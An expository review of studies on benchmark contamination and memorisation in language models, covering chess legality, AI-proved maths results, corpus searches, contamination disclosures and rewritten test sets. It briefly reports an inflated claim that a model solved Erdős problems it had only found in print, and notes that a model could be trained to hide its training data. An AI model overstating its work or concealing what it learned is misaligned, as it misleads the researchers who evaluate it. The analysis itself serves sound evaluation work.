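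Scattered positions are harder partly because the side to move is often in check, which is unrelated to familiarity. This was true of 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of well-known positions and 3.4% of random-move ones. A player in check must deal with it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards, depending on the model. Check does not explain all of the added difficulty, since GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on random-move positions to 51.7% on scattered ones when Pleiss and colleagues left out all positions in check.

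Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% is also too high. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and in 200 of the 500 scattered positions Claude reached that limit by writing out its reasoning before giving a move. They had asked only for the move and a short justification, so they counted an answer that was cut off without a legal move as illegal. Of the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal, although those positions may have been easier.

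Reasoning considerably reduces illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed no illegal moves in the 500 random-move positions, none of which was in the database. On scattered positions, 0.9% of its moves were illegal when it was not in check and 21.9% when it was, so most of the remaining failures involved check.

Even legal moves could be bad. In one scattered position, White was in check but could keep a clear advantage by moving the king to the correct square. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all proposed illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 identified the check and responded with a legal capture, but this worsened White's position by 992 centipawns.

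Pleiss and colleagues interpret the effect of reasoning less favourably. They point out that it increased the ratio of centipawn loss on scattered positions to loss on well-known ones from about 16 to about 25. But the ratio rose only because reasoning reduced the loss on well-known positions by an even larger proportion than the 65% reduction on scattered ones.

They also calculate the improvement per 1,000 tokens of output, which was 22.5% on well-known positions, 7.2% on random-move positions and 3.8% on scattered ones, and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. However, this measure is biased against hard problems, because improvement cannot exceed 100% however many tokens a problem takes. GPT-5 used an average of about 11,800 tokens on random-move positions, so even perfect play could not have scored above 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. Reasoning reduced the loss on those positions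 by 85%, more than on either of the other types.

The study gives good evidence that models answering without much reasoning apply the rules of chess unreliably in unfamiliar positions. The evidence is much weaker for models that reason at length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the only model tested with lengthy reasoning, and it did fairly well on new but ordinary-looking positions.

### Problems nobody had solved

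If nobody has solved a problem, a model cannot have memorised the solution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model proved results on 372 open mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors.

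On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a Hilbert space (here, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles). Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

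The model answered "no" to the invariant subspace problem. That word is in every training set, and a guess would have been right half the time, so only the proof is novel. Recalling the literature could have misled the model, because two preprints from 2023 claimed the opposite. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rerunning the formal proof in three checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians had already published counterexamples for the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s.

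A proof checker cannot detect whether someone has already published the result. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains an archive of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. The executive responsible deleted the post. A list of open problems can record only the solutions its maintainer knows about, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In May 2026, Bloom put his name to a paper verifying that an OpenAI model had settled a question Erdős posed in 1946.

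Before crediting a model with a new result, researchers therefore need to search for the same theorem under other names, and for stronger theorems that imply it. They should also check whether the method already existed, including in anything the model read while working. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) notes that Claude read a construction from a related OpenAI result on 5 November, nine days before it completed its proof. Claude connected the blocks of the construction differently and solved a harder problem, so the result is new although part of the method is not. Credit for a method can also be disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected an announcement about the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish researchers. RTVE's *El "juego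 de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that these researchers insist the method is theirs.

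## Judging novelty against the whole pretraining corpus

Lewis and colleagues judged the novelty of factual questions and answers against only the training part of each dataset, and one of their own results suggests that this reference set was too small. On WebQuestions, the closed-book T5-11B got 22.0% of the questions with novel answers right, while BART got 1.6%. Both were trained on the same 3,417 questions, none of which has these answers. T5-11B was also trained on the 361 development questions, but so few could explain only a small part of the difference. The most likely source of the rest is T5-11B's pretraining text, which included many Wikipedia sentences.

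The novel answers in WebQuestions include Queen Victoria and Paddington, which count as novel only because its few thousand training questions leave out most famous names. Open Natural Questions has 23 times as many training questions, so its novel answers are more obscure, and T5-11B correctly answered only 9.4% of the questions that had them.

To find out how much of such a score is recall from pretraining, researchers need to know what the pretraining corpus contains.

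The string filters that developers use to remove test items from a corpus usually compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the makers of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, removed every sample that shared a 13-gram with the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, MMLU or ARC. This catches exact copies of a long mathematics problem, which contains many such runs. But the question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" has only eight words, too few for a run of 13. A film review naming the actor would share even fewer consecutive words with the question. N-gram filters therefore miss most of the documents that could teach a model the answer.

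### Searching 97 million documents

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, looked for documents of that second kind. They used nanochat, a family of small language models that Andrej Karpathy released in 2025 with the code and data needed to train them. The models in the study learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a program had rated as educational. Karpathy's version has 97,230,848 documents. For each test question, Gu and colleagues took three steps:

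1. BM25 retrieves the top 100 documents.
2. A program looks for an accepted answer in these documents, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads up to 256 words on either side of each match and judges whether the text answers the question.

A question is "supported" if at least one document passes all three steps, and otherwise "unsupported". For example, the question of when anyone was last on the moon is supported, because one document states that nobody has walked there since December 1972. For the question of who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about, the accepted answer is Rihanna. A retrieved document mentions Rihanna, but only as someone Icelandic musicians have worked with, so it fails the third step.

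| Dataset | Questions | Answer found in the top 100 documents | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 73.9% | 66.2% |
| SQuAD | 10,570 | 78.9% | 70.9% |

About one in ten questions with a matching answer had only accidental matches. In Natural Questions, 33.8% of questions are unsupported and a similar share, 36.4%, have answers that are novel relative to the fine-tuning set, but these are not necessarily the same questions. For example, a question about Bob Geldof's film role has a paraphrase in the fine-tuning set whether or not FineWeb-Edu mentions the film.

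Gu and colleagues then tested eight versions of nanochat on the supported questions. The models first answered from memory, then with about 200 words from a supporting document. Exact match is more lenient here than in the early studies, because any output that contains an accepted answer counts as correct.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions: memory → passage | SQuAD: memory → passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
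| d20 (three versions) | 561 million | 0.3–0.4% → 2.1–2.8% | 0.3–0.5% → 1.6–2.2% |
| d32 (two versions) | 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8% → 46.8–51.6% | 11.4–12.2% → 46.5–48.3% |
| d34 (three versions) | 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0% → 47.9–50.3% | 14.1–16.7% → 47.6–51.2% |

Karpathy's own d32 was the only model they tested from memory on unsupported questions. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 0.8% of the unsupported questions (about ten of 1,220) and 19.6% of the supported ones. On SQuAD, the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%.

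Gu and colleagues treat the low scores on unsupported questions as a check on their labels. If the search had missed many facts that the model had learned, the model should have answered more of these questions correctly. But the check can't detect missed facts that are worded differently in the corpus than in the accepted answer. Suppose the accepted answer is a weight in kilograms and the corpus gives it only in pounds. The second step finds no match, so the question is labelled unsupported. If the model had learned the weight in pounds and answered in pounds, exact match would mark it wrong, and the score would stay low.

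Unsupported questions, such as who plays Gram on the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, may also be harder for any model. Testing a model trained on a different corpus would help to separate difficulty from exposure, much as testing an untrained retriever did for the original subsets. Newer versions of nanochat might work, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining them on another corpus, ClimbMix. The labels in *NanoKnow* therefore do not apply to those versions.

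### Which documents the model processed

Even the FineWeb-Edu models did not all learn from the same text. According to *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), d32 was trained on 38 billion tokens, whereas the collection that Gu and colleagues searched has roughly 100 billion. Some supported questions may therefore depend on documents outside d32's training text, which would make its recall of the text it was trained on look worse than it was.

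This also complicates the comparison between model sizes. Gu and colleagues interpret d34's higher scores as evidence that larger models memorise more. But d34 has only about 17% more parameters than d32, and *nanochat-d34-finetuned*, which describes one version of d34, reports 88 billion tokens of pretraining text, more than twice as much as d32 had. Greater exposure may therefore explain the improvement just as well as size does.

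They also suggest that d20 is too small to memorise the answers. However, according to the programmer Simon Willison, d20 trains on about 24 GB of the collection by default, while Gu and colleagues searched 171 GB. The d20 models also failed on at least 97% of the questions when the answer was in the prompt. A model that can't copy an answer from a short passage will also do badly when answering from memory, even if it has stored the answer.

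Later training stages add more text. Willison lists 460,000 conversations and more than 100,000 multiple-choice and mathematics questions in the default recipe's second stage. Gu and colleagues searched only the pretraining corpus, so their reference set excludes this later text.

### Answer frequency and supplied passages

To measure frequency, Gu and colleagues counted the documents that passed all three steps for each question. They called a question rare if it had 1 to 5 such documents and high-frequency if it had at least 51. For the larger models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on high-frequency questions as on rare ones. Because Gu and colleagues examined only 100 documents per question, a fact stated in 100 documents and one stated in 100,000 could get the same count.

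Supplying a relevant passage raised accuracy and weakened its relationship with frequency, especially on SQuAD. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy. When one version of d32 received a passage without the answer, its score on Natural Questions fell from 22.6% to 19.4%, as judged by a language model. It scored 49.2% with only the right passage, but 37.8% when four irrelevant ones came between that passage and the question.

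Even when given the original SQuAD passage, the larger models did better on supported questions. Karpathy's d32 scored 67.2% on these and 55.4% on unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowledge from pretraining adds to what a passage supplies. But when a language model graded the answers by meaning, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 4.8 (73.6% against 68.8%), so much of the first gap came from wording. Long or unusually worded answers are less likely to appear in a web document and harder to reproduce exactly, so they can lower the exact-match score on unsupported questions even if pretraining made no difference.

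Counting how often a fact occurs is more informative than counting how often a name occurs. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked which person, place or other entity each mention in English Wikipedia referred to, then trained models on the text and tested them on PopQA. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of text chunks that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, ahead of the count for either one alone and the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. The one-billion-parameter model got 66% right when subject and answer often occurred together, but 7.4% overall, because most of PopQA concerns obscure facts. Larger models did better mainly on pairs that shared at least 100 chunks.

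How often a fact appears in training doesn't determine whether a model will know it. The same model learned some facts that occurred fewer than ten times in a stretch of training and forgot others that occurred more than 1,000 times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar instability when researchers continue a model's pretraining on updated facts. An entity's earlier frequency best predicted whether the model learned the new fact, but even facts about common entities faded after a few passes through the data.

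When a passage contains the answer, how often its names appear in the training data may hardly matter. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names in their 100 Wikipedia texts occurred in the training data of Olmo 3. The counts had no clear relationship with how much accuracy fell when invented names replaced the real ones (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). However, their measure averages the counts of separate names, so it is weak evidence of how often the corpus stated the facts in each text.

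### Seen or unseen, right or wrong

Gu and colleagues labelled existing questions. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, instead built new sets of seen and unseen questions for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, whose training data are also public. They combined exposure with correctness in four cells:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seen in training** | Robust memorisation | Knowledge attrition |
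| **Not seen in training** | Systematic generalisation | Epistemic void |

The seen questions are about entities named in web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers sampled from the training data. A program counted exact matches for each entity's name across the whole corpus. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, then wrote four-option questions, each from a selected passage. Some questions are about frequent entities ("head") and others are about entities whose names occur exactly once ("tail").

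The unseen questions concern events after 25 March 2025, which Ye and colleagues use as the cutoff for OLMo 2. They come from RealTime QA, a set of questions about current news, and from Wikipedia articles on current events. Models might still answer some of them from older knowledge, so Ye and colleagues removed the answer options and asked models of three sizes to answer each question 11 times. They dropped every question for which any of the 33 answers was right. The main results use the remaining 220 questions from RealTime QA and 524 from Wikipedia.

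Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this filter selects questions the tested models fail, so low scores on those questions are partly a result of the filter. They also report results without it in an appendix. All figures below are percentages of correct choices with no worked examples in the prompt, and guessing would give 25%.

| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
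| Seen, academic | 75.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| Seen, web | 70.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 33.9 | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 24.6 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Current events, filtered | 32.9 | 36.4 | 43.8 |
| Current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 52.6 | 60.5 |

Without the filter, the largest model's gap between web questions and current events shrinks from 36 points to 20. The paper's claim that accuracy on unseen content stays below 50% at every model size holds only for the filtered questions and RealTime QA. Filtering raised the scores on RealTime QA, although it should have lowered them by removing the easier questions. Ye and colleagues do not explain this, so those two rows are hard to interpret.

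The remaining gap cannot all be due to exposure, because the questions also differ in source and subject. A language model wrote the seen questions from passages chosen for their factual content, while the others concern recent news. To hold difficulty constant, researchers would need to give both sets to a model trained before the web pages and papers existed, or to one trained after the news events.

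The filtered results also show why a correct answer to an unseen question need not be "systematic generalisation". The largest model had failed these questions 11 times when it had to write an answer, but it picked the right option about 44% of the time, presumably because it could rule out some options as implausible.

The same problem affects the results for tail entities. At 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the models got 53.6%, 60.9% and 68.2% of these questions right, compared with 86.5%, 87.7% and 92.2% for head entities. The tail scores are only six to eight points above the unfiltered scores on current events, which the models had not seen at all, so the models may have got many of the tail questions right by using the answer options rather than by recalling a single mention.

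Ye and colleagues argue that the smallest model had stored many tail facts that it failed to express. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. It gave the correct answers to tail questions an average score of 84%, compared with the model's own accuracy of 53.6%. However, it also gave correct answers about unfiltered current events an average score of 81%. The classifier could evidently do nearly as well on facts missing from the training data, so its score is weak evidence that the model had stored the tail facts.

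Exposure mattered much less for problems that a model can work out. The largest OLMo 2 model solved 90.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in its training data on the first attempt and 87.6% of the test problems. On GSM1K, a newly written set of similar problems, it solved 82.4%.

### Judging its own answers

Ye and colleagues also asked each model whether a proposed answer was correct. The largest model judged 83.8% of answers correctly on seen academic questions, but only 53% to 55% on the filtered unseen questions. They conclude that models' accuracy in judging their own answers falls on unseen material to about the 50% expected from guessing.

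Random judgement is a poor baseline here because a model whose answers are right 83% of the time can judge them with 83% accuracy by calling every answer correct. The last column gives the best score from always giving the same verdict, calculated from the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in the previous table. This assumes that the judged answers were right as often as the answers in that table.

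| Questions | Accuracy of self-assessment | Always the same reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen, academic | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Seen, web | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 66.9% | 58.2% |
| Current events, filtered | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Current events, unfiltered | 64.3% | 60.5% |

By this standard, the model gained almost nothing from judging each seen answer separately. It gained a few points on the unfiltered unseen questions, so the evidence for a collapse at the boundary of the training data is weak. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

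The smallest model seems to have rejected most answers, whatever the question, which would explain its results more simply than the overconfidence Ye and colleagues suggest. It judged 28.0% of answers correctly on seen academic questions and 66.3% on filtered current events. A model that called every answer incorrect would score almost the same, 24.5% and 67.1%, and the smallest model recognised only about 14% to 16% of its correct answers in these two sets.

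### What a corpus search misses

Every result of this kind depends on the search used to sort the questions. A string search finds only exact matches for its query. In a Wikipedia article about the quarterback Josh Allen, his team appears once as "the Buffalo Bills" and then as "the Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team". A search for the full name misses the later mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also returns documents about the city and the animal.

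Gottesman and colleagues measured both kinds of error for 1,000 entities. Their annotated index found more correct mentions than string search did for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. Adding alternative names to the string search made it worse on the whole. With many results per entity, 27% of the matches from one search that included them were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name and at least 97% for the annotated index.

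Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the corpus lacks a fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares accuracy with the frequency of names, leaves out names with a count of zero for this reason. A zero may mean that the program failed to link a mention to its entity, or that the mention was in text that was not counted. For OLMo 2, the counts came from a random 10% of the documents, so many rare names could have appeared only in the other 90%.

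The search in *NanoKnow* can also fail at the first step. BM25 ranks documents higher when they repeat the question's words, so a document that states the fact in other words may fall below the top 100. If the question uses common words, hundreds of irrelevant documents can rank above the only useful one.

Facts that the corpus implies but doesn't state are even harder to judge. A two-hop question is labelled unsupported if its two facts are in different documents, even though a model could combine them. A better string search would not change this label, and it shouldn't, because combining facts from two documents is a different ability from recalling a fact from one.

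A search can also count a fact as present when the corpus does not state it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as present when its two entities, or alternative names for them, occur in the same sentence. This works for a sentence stating that Boeing Commercial Airplanes builds the Boeing 747. But a sentence stating only that Jane Austen died in Winchester would also count as evidence of where she is buried, because it contains her name and the correct city. The third step in *NanoKnow* is meant to remove such matches, but its success depends on how reliably Qwen3-8B judges them.

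### Redrawing the three categories

An answer that doesn't appear in any of 79,168 training question-answer pairs will often appear somewhere in a corpus of 97 million documents. Gu and colleagues found the answer string for 73.9% of Natural Questions in only 100 documents per question, and a search of the whole corpus would find more. Larger corpora may contain nearly every answer string. The novel-answer category would then contain only a few oddly worded answers, and the seen-answer category would include both well-known facts and facts that no document states.

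With such a corpus as the reference set, the categories have to depend on the connection between question and answer:

- **Seen question:** the corpus contains a paraphrase of the question with the same answer, for example on a quiz website. This keeps the original definition.
- **Stated fact:** the corpus does not contain the question, but at least one document states the fact that answers it. The sentence about the moon in December 1972 is an example.
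- **Unstated fact:** no document states the fact, even if the answer string occurs elsewhere. If the search was right about "Love Yourself", the question with the answer Rihanna belongs here.

The second category replaces "seen answer" and the third replaces "novel answer". The third needs to be split into facts that a model can infer from other facts and arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. For problems that have to be worked out, a semantic duplicate is equivalent to the stated fact, because it supplies the method without repeating the question.

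Neither *NanoKnow* nor *LUMOS* separates seen questions from seen answers. A question about the date of the last moon landing would count as supported whether the corpus contained a quiz page with the question and answer or an encyclopedia article that gives the date. The model that checks each passage could also check whether it contains the question, which would separate the two categories with little extra work.

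For stated facts, recording only whether the fact appears in the corpus also loses information, because accuracy differs so much between facts with a few supporting documents and those with dozens. A report should therefore break down scores by the number of supporting documents found. But counting facts across a whole corpus takes a lot of computing time. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight H100 processors to annotate 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of OLMo 2's training text. At that rate, the same processors would take about 15 years to annotate all of it.

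An easier check is to draw 100 questions from the unstated category and have people search the corpus for each answer under other names, units and wordings. If they found none, the 95% interval for the share the program had missed would run from 0 to about 4%, assuming their own search missed nothing.

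## Testing models whose training data are secret

Researchers need a model's training corpus to sort test questions by what the corpus contains, but most leading developers keep theirs secret. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that the designer of a test used to specify both the training and the test questions, whereas developers now choose the training data and other researchers write the tests. Developers often withhold their data, and researchers often publish their tests online, where developers may collect them to train the next model.

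A 2024 review of 30 models passed nine. Four of these had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published figures for the overlap between training and test data, with a description of their method. Google had reported on Gemini 1.5 Pro in too little detail to count, and the other 20 developers had published no analysis. The standard was lenient, because the review did not judge the quality of developers' methods.

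### What developers disclosed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic discussed contamination in its system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had searched its whole pretraining corpus for CharXiv, a test with questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-answer pairs, although it had filtered out the test's images. It also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, which draws on university exams and textbooks. Anthropic could not estimate how much this had raised the model's score, so it left the score out.

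Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in models' answers to SWE-bench, a family of tests in which a model fixes problems in real software. A program based on Claude compared each proposed fix with the original programmers' fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. Copied comments, for example, counted as evidence, but code that any competent programmer would write did not. Anthropic then dropped every problem on which any model looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At the program's main setting, this removed 8–15% of each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the original lead was 13.1 points (93.9% to 80.8%).

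This is good evidence that copying does not explain the lead, but weaker evidence about the 93.9% itself. A model that has memorised the idea behind a fix but writes its own code would pass the check.

OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks, for up to 15 turns per task, to elicit what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and could have revealed part of it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected.

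Flawed tasks provided another clue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one that required a setting not mentioned in the task. The model's written reasoning included the version of the software in which that setting had appeared.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Outsiders cannot tell from the scores alone how much of such a rise is due to exposure.

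### Fresh questions matched to an old test

The most direct substitute for searching the training data is to write a new test that closely resembles an old one. If a model does worse on the new test, it may have memorised part of the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

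The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of the 2,108 problems. After a quality check, the researchers selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

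To compare difficulty, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed would make it easier. People also tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also tested two models trained before GSM8K existed and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. But one of them, GPT-2, scored under 1% on both, so its scores could hardly have differed.

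The largest drop was eight points, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat. The strongest models of the time scored almost the same on both tests. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old test and 92.9% on the new one. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, fell from 56.6% but still solved 50.4% of the new problems.

### What can explain a gap

The drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 75.2% to 69.0%, looks like a sign of memorisation, but its size may also depend on the prompt. Zhang, Da and colleagues ran every model with two prompts. The standard prompt included five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative had eight from elsewhere and asked for a slightly different answer format.

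| Model | Standard prompt: GSM8K → GSM1k | Alternative prompt: GSM8K → GSM1k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% → 69.0% | 77.4% → 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% → 75.0% | 74.2% → 75.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B | 82.6% → 75.4% | 82.0% → 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7% → 21.7% | 76.0% → 69.6% |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain Llama's first gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gap is 6.2 ± 3.5 points. With the alternative prompt, it is 2.3 ± 3.3 points, which is compatible with no gap.

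Testing many models also produces some large gaps by luck. If none of the 63 models had a real gap, about three should still show a significant drop at the 5% level in a one-tailed test. The test found significant drops in 22 models with the standard prompt and 16 with the alternative, so luck cannot account for most of them.

The human results are evidence against the new problems being harder. So is the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had about the same GSM8K score as Llama but scored only slightly lower on the new problems. The comparison between the two models is imperfect, because GPT-3.5's training data are also secret and a problem can be harder for one model than for another.

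Scoring can even reverse the gap between a model's results on the old and new tests. DeepSeek-Math did slightly better on the new test with the standard prompt and much worse with the alternative. Its score of 18.7% with the alternative prompt probably reflects answers in the wrong format, since it got 76.0% with the standard one.

The remaining possible explanations are recall of the test problems and less direct exposure, such as training on problems modelled on GSM8K or choosing among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. To look for recall, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a gap of over seven points with both prompts, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The researchers suspect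 that its training passed on information about the correct solutions without including the problems. Llemma, a family of models with public training data, had a few GSM8K problems in its data and assigned the text a high probability, but it had almost no gap.

The evidence suggests that Llama 3 8B Instruct had some form of exposure to GSM8K, but does not show that it had memorised the test problems.

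### The same problem with different details

Writing 1,205 problems and checking them cost about $180,000. Changing the details of existing problems is cheaper. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each template with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models were less accurate on these variants than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

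A lower score on problems with changed numbers suggests that the model relied on the original details, as Schaeffer and colleagues' small models did when they failed every problem with new numbers. But the score can also fall because the new numbers are larger or more awkward, which makes the arithmetic harder. A model that does equally well on the variants may still have trained on the original, because a memorised method works with any numbers. Zhang, Da and colleagues add that changing the numbers covers only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

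Anthropic used a similar check for CharXiv after finding the test in its training data. It altered 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that memorisation contributed little. That is plausible, but the improvement across all three models suggests that the altered items may have been easier, which could have hidden a small effect of recall.

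Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged, so it tests only whether a model relies on the wording. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by nine points, perhaps because it had written the new wording. With so few questions, changes of this size for a single model are weak evidence, and rewording may also make a question less clear.

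### Questions from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a question about something that happened after developers collected its training data. Researchers can therefore compare its scores on older and newer questions of the same kind. The simplest case is a programming contest that regularly publishes new problems. OpenAI reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on problems from the contest site Codeforces, but according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. Difficulty could explain that result only if the recent problems were far harder.

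Most comparisons are less clear. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year across its two papers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in 2024. Its average score over 16 attempts at each problem was 18.3% on the 2024 problems and 6.9% on the 2025 problems. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, it solved four of the 2024 problems (13.3%) and five of the 2025 problems (16.7%). The 16-attempt average for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, which suggests that the 2025 problems may have been harder for models of this size.

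Whether a model could have trained on the content of a question depends on when that content first appeared, not when the test was published. A new test made from old Wikipedia articles may therefore contain material from the model's training data. Even a test made from new content can soon become outdated, because the next generation of models may train on it. Researchers can keep replacing the questions, but then they can't directly compare scores from one year to the next.

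A closed-book model also has no information about events after its training cutoff, such as a later election, so a low score on factual questions about them shows only that it lacks this information. Ye and colleagues partly avoided this problem by offering answer options for questions about recent news, which let the model guess. Giving the model a news article or a search tool makes the test fairer, but the test then measures reading and searching.

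### Completing a truncated question

Completion tests check whether a model has memorised the question itself. Fascendini and colleagues asked models to continue truncated riddles, and Wu and colleagues did the same with several mathematics tests, including MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly.

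| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100 problems) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Given the first part of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems, but none of the test problems published after its release. This is very strong evidence that it had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems. The newer problems are a control, showing how often a model can guess the ending of a problem it has never seen. When the models were given the first 80% of each problem, their scores on the newer AIME 2025 problems rose from zero to 16.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B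 and 10.0% for Llama, presumably because the last few words are often predictable.

The test can easily miss memorisation. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions, but the version trained further to follow instructions and reason completed 7.4%. That version may well have kept much of what the base version had memorised while becoming less likely to continue a text. Outsiders can usually test only the finished version of a commercial model, so a failure to complete questions is weak evidence that they were not in its training data. A developer could also train a model specifically not to reveal its training data.

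Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models could answer the truncated problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given 60% of each problem, and 72.2% when given the complete problems. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 right whether it received 40% of the text or all of it.

The paper compares the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems, so it could not have done much better on truncated ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better comparison because it solved 43.6% of the complete problems. It solved 15.0% of the truncated ones, though some of those may have been lucky matches, because the scoring checked only for the correct final answer.

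### Random rewards and the Qwen models

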